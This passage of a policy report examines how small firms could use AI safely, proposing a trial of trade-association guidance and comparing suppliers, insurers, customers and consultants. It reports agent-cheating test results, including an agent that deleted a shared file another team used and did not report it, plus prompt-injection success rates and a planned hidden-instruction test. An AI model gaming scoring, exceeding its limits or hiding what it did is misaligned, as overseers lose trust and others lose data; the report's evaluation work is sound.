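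But the facilities in that study had about 400 employees on average, and getting certified could cost each one $25,000 to more than $100,000. A 12-person firm would need a much cheaper way to get a similar benefit.

### What small firms have on paper

Most small firms have not adopted AI guidance even symbolically. In *Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in small businesses* (2026), Vido, the AI safety lead at the accounting software company MYOB, reports that 85% of Australian SMEs have no formal AI policy. The figure comes from MYOB's own survey, and the article also recommends MYOB's products as safely built. Vido doesn't say whether the 85% includes firms that don't use AI, which hardly need a policy. Still, the UK government's survey found that written policies were even rarer among micro firms that use AI.

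Larger organisations are ahead by less than one might expect. Only 37% of security leaders say their organisation has a formal AI policy, slightly fewer than a year earlier, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *2026 Small Business Cybersecurity Awareness & Practices Survey* (2026), developed with the US government's cybersecurity agency, covered 1,000 business leaders in 10 industries. The alliance concludes that small businesses have adopted AI faster than they have learned to govern it. It also found that firms don't always use their security tools properly, so counting tools overstates how safe the firms are. But the respondents' firms ranged from two people to a thousand employees, according to SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* (2026), so averages may not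 describe the smallest ones.

Counting policies is a poor way to measure safety, because a firm may ignore its policy and a sole trader can be careful without writing anything down. Similarly, DSIT found that far more businesses had all five Cyber Essentials protections than held the certificate.

Surveys of employees come closer to measuring practice. In a 2025 poll of 6,500 people in seven countries, 43% said they share sensitive work information with AI tools, and 58% of AI users had received no training on the security or privacy risks, according to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*. Some of those who shared information were presumably breaking a company rule, while others worked for firms that had no such rule. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to ask about both policy and staff behaviour at the same firm.

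*Navigating the Grey Zone* (Finta, Utassy and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier research, argues that a lack of staff, money and expertise pushes SMEs into complying only on paper, even when they don't intend to deceive anyone. It proposes a three-tier approach that a firm can introduce in stages, but says the solution is a change of attitude towards "human-centric AI stewardship", not more compliance tools. This doesn't follow from its diagnosis. If an owner lacks time and expertise, ready-made test questions would help more than a new attitude.

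People who advise on AI policy have made similar observations. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #5* summarises a two-hour discussion in Singapore in November 2024 among a small group from industry, regulators and universities. Participants thought complicated, expensive requirements push SMEs towards "superficial compliance or complete inaction". One wanted regulators to name the uses that concern them, so that a small firm would know what to do about each. Another said SMEs want to be able to show they followed the available guidance if something goes wrong.

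The wish for proof, though understandable, can encourage the behaviour that Meyer and Rowan describe. A firm can easily show a dated policy to a court or an angry customer, but it is harder to show that its chatbot would have given the right answer on most days. An association could reduce this problem by asking for proof that depends on the work, such as the firm's log of chatbot errors, which is difficult to produce without reading the conversations. A determined owner could still invent the entries.

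### A trial that an association could run

None of these studies tested whether an association's AI guidance changes what small firms do. An association of letting agents could test this at a modest cost by choosing at random which local branches get help first, since it probably can't help them all at once anyway.

The help might consist of a one-page procedure, a set of test questions, a review of common chatbot products and an hour with an adviser. Half the branches would get it immediately and the rest six months later. The association should randomise whole branches, because agents who meet regularly would share the advice.

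Researchers would send 30 questions to each member's public chatbot before the help starts, and another 30 just before the remaining branches receive it. Both sets would cover the same topics in different wording, so that an agency couldn't pass by correcting 30 specific answers. Graders shouldn't know which agencies had help.

| Outcome | How researchers would measure it |
|---|---|
| Serious errors (the main outcome) | The share of the 30 questions to which the chatbot gives an answer that could harm a tenant or cost them money |
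| Emergencies and privacy | Whether the chatbot refers a gas leak to the emergency number and refuses to reveal another tenant's details |
| Access | A member of staff shows on a video call which files and mailboxes the chatbot can open |
| Checking | The date of the last entry in the agency's error log, and what staff did about it |
| Paperwork | Whether the agency has a written AI policy |
| Cost | Staff hours spent on the procedure |

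Measuring all of these would show where the guidance fails. If more agencies have a policy but few keep a log, the guidance has mainly produced paperwork. If staff keep their logs but the chatbots make as many errors as before, the association should rewrite the procedure, since following it more closely would not help.

The number of chatbots needed depends on how large an effect the association hopes to detect. Assume that the average chatbot makes a serious error on 20% of the questions and that the help cuts this by a fifth, to 16%. The reduction of a fifth matches Viswanathan and colleagues' estimate for safety certificates, and the other figures here are guesses that a small pilot could improve. The standard formula is

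chatbots per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. SD, the standard deviation, measures how much error rates vary between chatbots, and here it is 12 percentage points. The difference to detect is 4 points. This gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 12² ÷ 4², or about 141 chatbots in each group. That number then needs three adjustments.

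| Adjustment | Calculation | Chatbots per group |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | From the formula | 141 |
| The first test partly predicts the second (correlation of 0.5) | × (1 − 0.5²) | 106 |
| Agencies in the same branch resemble one another (five chatbots per branch, correlation of 0.05) | × (1 + 4 × 0.05) | 127 |
| Some agencies will remove their chatbot (15%) | ÷ 0.85 | 150 |

The trial therefore needs about 300 chatbots in 60 branches. Grading 18,000 answers at a minute each would take 300 hours, which a university team could manage.

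Finding 300 chatbots would be harder. If 6% of members have one, the same share as among UK firms with 10 to 49 employees, the association would need about 5,000 members. The average association in the Trade Association Forum's survey represents only about 1,000 businesses, so several associations might have to run the trial together.

Low take-up would be an even bigger problem. If only half of the agencies used the help they were offered, the average difference between the groups would shrink from 4 points to 2, and the trial would need four times as many chatbots. The association could avoid this by first asking which members want help and would agree to the tests, then randomising only the branches of those that say yes. The results would then apply only to keen members, but these are the firms an association is most likely to reach.

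Another reason to study firms that volunteer is that researchers shouldn't send a firm false reports of gas leaks without its permission. The agency would need a way to identify these tests before it called out an engineer, but one that its chatbot couldn't detect.

The trial could underestimate the benefit of help if both groups use the same suppliers. When an agency that had help reports a wrong answer, its supplier may fix it for every customer, which would also improve chatbots in the other group. Researchers should ask suppliers what they changed during the six months and why.

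The trial would miss staff's private use of ChatGPT, but researchers could adapt the method for AI agents. With the owner's consent, they could test for prompt injection by emailing the firm a harmless hidden instruction, such as "reply with the word pineapple".

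## Would suppliers, customers, insurers or advisers do better?

When an owner gives an AI agent access to the firm's mailbox, others besides a trade association could help protect the firm. The agent's supplier could block it from sending mail, a large customer could forbid such agents in a contract, an insurer could refuse to pay for the damage, and an IT consultant could set the agent up safely. These routes differ in how many small firms they reach, how well they fit a firm's work, whether they can make the firm comply, and whether somebody profits from the advice. A trade association knows its members' work but has little power over them, and perhaps only one small firm in ten belongs to one.

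### Suppliers can change the product

A supplier that changes a default setting, such as whether its booking assistant can see card details, reaches all its customers at once, including those who never think about AI.

But a setting controls what a product can do, not how people use it. The supplier of a general assistant can't tell whether a letting agent checks a notice period before quoting it to a tenant, and may not realise that a tenant who reports a gas leak needs the emergency number instead of an appointment. Safe defaults can also cost the supplier sales, because an AI agent that needs approval for every payment is tedious to use and a rival may sell one that doesn't need it.

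Suppliers also choose which model runs inside their product, and this matters more than most owners probably realise. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it takes a shortcut instead of doing the job properly, for example by tampering with the scoring system or crossing a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

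Gray Swan has tested 20 models on 25 scenarios, with several repeats.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

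At these rates, an agent that did 500 similar tasks a year would cheat about 4 times with the best model and 314 times with the worst. A small firm would probably see less cheating, because Gray Swan presumably chose scenarios in which cheating was possible. The ranking of the best models is also uncertain. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance cannot explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

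The developer's name is a poor guide, since one Google model scored 8.0% and another scored 62.8%. An owner would need to know the exact model and version, which a supplier may not disclose and can change without notice.

A model that rarely cheats is not necessarily safe in other ways. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, while attacks on an Nvidia model succeeded 94.3% of the time, apparently when attackers had up to 15 attempts. For the two-person heating-parts firm, whose agent reads emails from strangers, that test is at least as relevant as the one on cheating. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

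### What a supplier's terms leave out

Suppliers also set rules for their customers. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* requires organisations that use its AI services to control who has access and to get any legally required consent. It forbids using the services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". That ban wouldn't help a letting agency decide which questions its chatbot should pass to staff. Few owners probably read such terms, so the terms are more useful after something goes wrong, when they give Microsoft grounds to act against a customer.

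A separate draft, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, covers how Microsoft's own models should behave. Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on it in September 2026, according to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026). Under the draft, a model must never resist being shut down, and should abandon a task if completing it would seriously breach the code. Text that a model finds in a file or on a web page has no authority over it by default, which is a defence against prompt injection. If Microsoft's models reliably followed these rules, small firms would benefit without doing anything.

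However, the draft covers only Microsoft's MAI models and not other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. For example, Microsoft hosts xAI's Grok models on its Foundry platform, where customers must also follow xAI's acceptable use policy. An owner who trusts a product because it comes from Microsoft could therefore be using a model that the draft code doesn't cover.

Microsoft is not yet using the draft to train its models either. It plans to publish a revised version around the end of the year to guide development from 2027. It describes the code as a goal rather than a guarantee. Hennis, who writes for a company that sells training in AI governance, advises firms to treat the code as evidence about a supplier, not as a safeguard.

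The draft makes whoever builds a product on the MAI models responsible for using them appropriately. If a café uses a ready-made booking assistant, the builder would normally be the software company that sold it. The café's contract with that company probably matters more than anything Microsoft publishes.

### Customers can put AI in the contract

A large customer can threaten to take its work away from a small firm, which is a much stronger threat than loss of association membership. Some customers already ask about AI. The UK Cabinet Office's 2024 procurement note on AI gives public bodies optional questions for bidders, including whether the service on offer will use AI. Many companies also tell their outside law firms not to use generative AI on the company's work without permission. It is unclear how many small firms face such clauses.

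A customer's ban on using AI without permission is hard for a small supplier to follow, because AI features now come with email, word processing and bookkeeping software. A two-person design studio could break the contract without noticing. If it depends on the customer, it may sign anyway and hope that nobody checks. A narrower clause would be easier to follow, such as one that forbids putting the customer's files into a tool that trains on them.

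Customers also write contract clauses to protect themselves. A corporate landlord has good reason to stop its letting agent from leaking the landlord's accounts. It has less reason to care whether the agent's chatbot gives tenants the right notice period, unless the landlord might have to pay for the mistake. The café's customers buy one coffee at a time, so they will never send it a contract about AI.

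### Insurers are excluding AI

Many US insurers are preparing to stop covering harm from AI. They mostly use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO, unrelated to the standards body with the same initials), which published six forms on generative AI in July 2025. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the forms' edition date as January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the three main exclusions. The examples in the table are illustrations.

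| Form | What the insurer no longer covers if generative AI is involved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A chatbot mishandles a report of a gas leak and an explosion injures a tenant |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury | An AI-written advert libels a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work | A builder relies on an AI calculation and a wall later collapses |

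The broadest form could remove cover from a firm that barely uses AI. Rosanes explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a claim only has to arise out of generative AI to be excluded, so a builder who used it for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job.

The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were already in force. Nearly all involved types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly hold. These records are insurers' filings with state regulators, so they don't show how many policies contain an exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

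An exclusion does not reward safer practice, because a careful firm loses the same cover as a careless one. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for certain other insurance policies, including those that cover professional mistakes. It even excludes claims about a firm's own AI policies and procedures, so having good ones does not help the firm keep its cover.

Exclusions could still make some firms more careful, since a firm that has to pay for its own mistakes has more reason to avoid them. But this only works if the owner knows about the exclusion. Rosanes points out that large construction companies employ risk managers to watch for such changes, while smaller contractors depend on their broker.

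Insurers could do better by charging careful firms less. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that firms adopt safer practices to get lower premiums, and that those practices then become cheaper and better understood. Cybersecurity offers some precedent. At a techUK (2026) panel, Matthew McDermott said insurers helped make security controls normal by asking for evidence of them.

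A few companies are trying this for AI. Armilla's *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* explains that the insurer considers evidence of good AI management alongside technical tests. Trout's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes how a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is developing the standards, audits and risk models that insurers need to price AI risk. Both companies have a commercial interest in this idea.

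An insurance discount would probably save a small firm too little to matter. Kovrr's *Receive Up to a 20% Discount on Your AI Insurance Premium* offers the discount to firms that use Kovrr's governance software. The letting agency's one-page procedure costs about £2,000 in staff time in its first year. A 20% discount would pay for that only if the agency's AI cover cost at least £10,000 a year, which is surely far more than a firm with 12 staff would spend.

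Cover for small firms is beginning to appear. HSB, an insurer owned by Munich Re, has introduced AI liability insurance for injury, property damage and advertising claims. According to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*, HSB will not sell it directly, but other insurers will add it to their own business policies once regulators approve. The insurance would help with the gas leak, but a guesthouse whose chatbot wrongly promises a refund suffers a purely financial loss, which general liability insurance mostly doesn't cover even without an AI exclusion.

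### Consultants know the firm but sell the work

An IT consultant can look at the firm's own systems, which nobody else in this comparison normally does. Many small firms already use an IT consultant, and far more businesses get cybersecurity advice from consultants than from trade associations.

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) argues that small and medium firms need "integrators", people who understand both how a business works and how to connect an AI agent to it safely. It describes three ways to set up an agent. A "read-first" agent can search and draft but cannot change anything. A "prepare-and-approve" agent prepares an email or booking for a person to confirm. A "standard-case" agent handles routine cases alone and passes everything unusual to staff. The heating-parts firm should have started with one of the first two, since Koch and Wellbrock advise against starting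 with agents that make large payments or legal commitments alone.

The paper also recommends a one-page charter for each agent that sets out the agent's purpose, what data it can use, what it may and may not do, who is responsible for it and how to shut it down. A consultant could complete this with an owner in an hour or two. But the paper's minimum for governing agents has 14 items, including an agent register, separate business and technical owners and an audit trail, which is too much for a firm of two. The paper does not test its framework in any firm.

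Koch and Wellbrock acknowledge that a firm cannot outsource knowledge of how its own work gets done. A consultant to a letting agency, for example, may not know what tenants ask at midnight unless someone at the agency explains it.

Consultants also have a financial interest in what they recommend. One who earns a fee for installing an agent, or a commission from its supplier, loses money by telling the owner to wait a year. The advice may still be good, since a consultant who causes an expensive mistake may lose the client. But an owner should ask how the consultant is paid, and an hourly fee that doesn't depend on whether the firm buys anything is safer than a commission.

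Public advisers are paid by the government, so they can tell an owner to cancel an AI agent that takes more time to supervise than it saves. But giving each of the UK's 5.7 million businesses one hour of advice a year would take about 3,600 full-time advisers, assuming each spends 1,600 hours a year with firms. Advising only the one in five that probably use AI regularly would still take about 700. Governments mostly publish guidance instead, which costs much less but leaves owners to apply it themselves.

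### Can an AI assistant give the advice?

Small firms that use ChatGPT every day could ask it how to use AI safely. This is cheap, available at any hour and can take the firm's circumstances into account, but it helps only if the answers are right.

In *TESSA*, Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026) tested this for the EU's AI Act. The tool, also called TESSA, is a customised version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, a published guide to the Act for SMEs, a list of AI uses sorted by risk, and human-approved legal updates. For each question, it identifies what the firm is doing with AI, its role under the Act and how risky the use is, then gives practical advice.

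The researchers put 100 questions to TESSA and ordinary ChatGPT, which both used the same underlying model. The questions covered ten topics, including AI literacy, banned practices and high-risk systems. An AI model first graded the answers. A lawyer who specialises in AI regulation then checked the grades and rated the answers in several other ways.

| Measure, out of 100 answers | TESSA | Ordinary ChatGPT |
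|---|---|---|
| Fully matched the expected answer, according to the AI grader | 90 | 83 |
| Fully matched the expected answer, according to the lawyer | 71 | 70 |
| Partly matched | 27 | 30 |
| Wrong or misleading | 2 | 0 |
| "Strong" for clarity | 99 | 92 |
| "Strong" for suitable governance advice | 84 | 76 |
| "Strong" for legal accuracy | 53 | 67 |
| "Strong" overall | 59 | 75 |

(The paper gives the AI grader's figure for ordinary ChatGPT as 87 in one place and 83 elsewhere.)

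Customising ChatGPT made its advice somewhat clearer and more practical but no more accurate. This is surprising because the researchers based the expected answers partly on the guide they had given TESSA, which should have favoured it. The difference between two wrong answers and none could easily be chance, but the 16-point gap in the lawyer's overall rating is harder to dismiss.

Most of the imperfect answers were incomplete, for example omitting a duty that applied to a particular role. Such an omission can still matter to an owner who doesn't know what is missing. If TESSA gets 2% of answers wrong, an owner who asks ten questions has about an 18% chance of at least one wrong answer.

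The AI grader was also much more generous than the lawyer, so an association should not rely on one AI model to approve another's legal advice.

The study has other limits. Sillberg and colleagues wrote the questions with AI help, and no small firm used TESSA as part of the test. Newer models may also do better. But the law has changed since the researchers tested both systems between April and June 2026. The EU weakened the duty on AI literacy in July, so an assistant that relied on the old text would now give the wrong answer about staff training. TESSA's process for approving updates could therefore become more valuable over time.

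Even a perfectly accurate assistant can't make anyone follow its advice. It also comes from a company that sells AI, and the study didn't test whether the assistant would recommend a rival's product, or no AI at all, to an owner.

### How the routes compare

The ratings below are judgements, and "independence" means independence from companies that sell AI.

| Route | Reach | Accuracy | Power to compel | Independence |
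|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade associations | Perhaps one small firm in ten | Good on the trade, weaker on the technology | Weak | Varies with sponsorship |
| Suppliers | All their customers | Good on the product, weaker on the trade | Strong over what the product does, weak over its use | Low |
| Large customers | Firms that sell to them | Good on the customer's own risks | Strong | Usually high, but they protect themselves |
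| Insurers | Firms with a relevant policy | Weak so far | Moderate, mostly at renewal | Fairly high |
| Consultants | Many small firms | Potentially the best, but varies widely | Weak | Low if they earn from sales |
| Public advice | Open to all, but few get individual help | Good on the law, general on the trade | Weak | High |
| AI assistants | Most firms that already use AI | Mostly right but often incomplete | None | Low |

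Suppliers and large customers can make small firms safer without having to persuade them, so a government with limited money should probably start there. Their main weakness is that they don't know, or don't care enough about, what goes wrong in a particular trade. An association knows this and could use it to influence what suppliers sell or what customers demand.

### Where an association adds most

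A supplier has little reason to change its chatbot for a single letting agency that pays £40 a month, or £480 a year. An association whose 500 members use the same chatbot represents £240,000 a year in sales. It could ask the supplier to block access to tenant files by default, send reports of gas leaks to the emergency number, name the model inside the product and warn customers before changing it. Agencies outside the association would get the safer product too. The association should take legal advice before organising a boycott of a supplier that refuses, but publishing each supplier's answers would carry less legal risk and let members choose for themselves.

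Associations can also save their members from answering the same questions for every customer, as the chemical distributors did with their shared audit. Suppose 300 letting agencies each receive five AI questionnaires a year from landlords. If each questionnaire takes four hours, the agencies spend 6,000 hours in total. A shared audit that takes each agency eight hours would cut this to 2,400. The saving disappears if the landlords keep sending their questionnaires, so the association should get them to agree in writing to drop the AI questions for agencies that pass. In return, it would probably have to let the landlords help design the audit.

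An association could start by reading insurers' new AI exclusions and telling members which ones to ask their broker about. Later it might negotiate a group policy that restores AI cover for members who follow a short procedure. Insurers have few past claims on which to base a price, so the association could offer them anonymised records of members' AI errors. It should tell members about any commission it earns on the policy.

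Firms that want help in person will probably still go to a consultant. An association could write a standard one-page charter for the agents its members use most, and list consultants who agree to follow it and to disclose their commissions. An upholsterer could then ask for a safe setup by name, even if they never read the association's newsletter.
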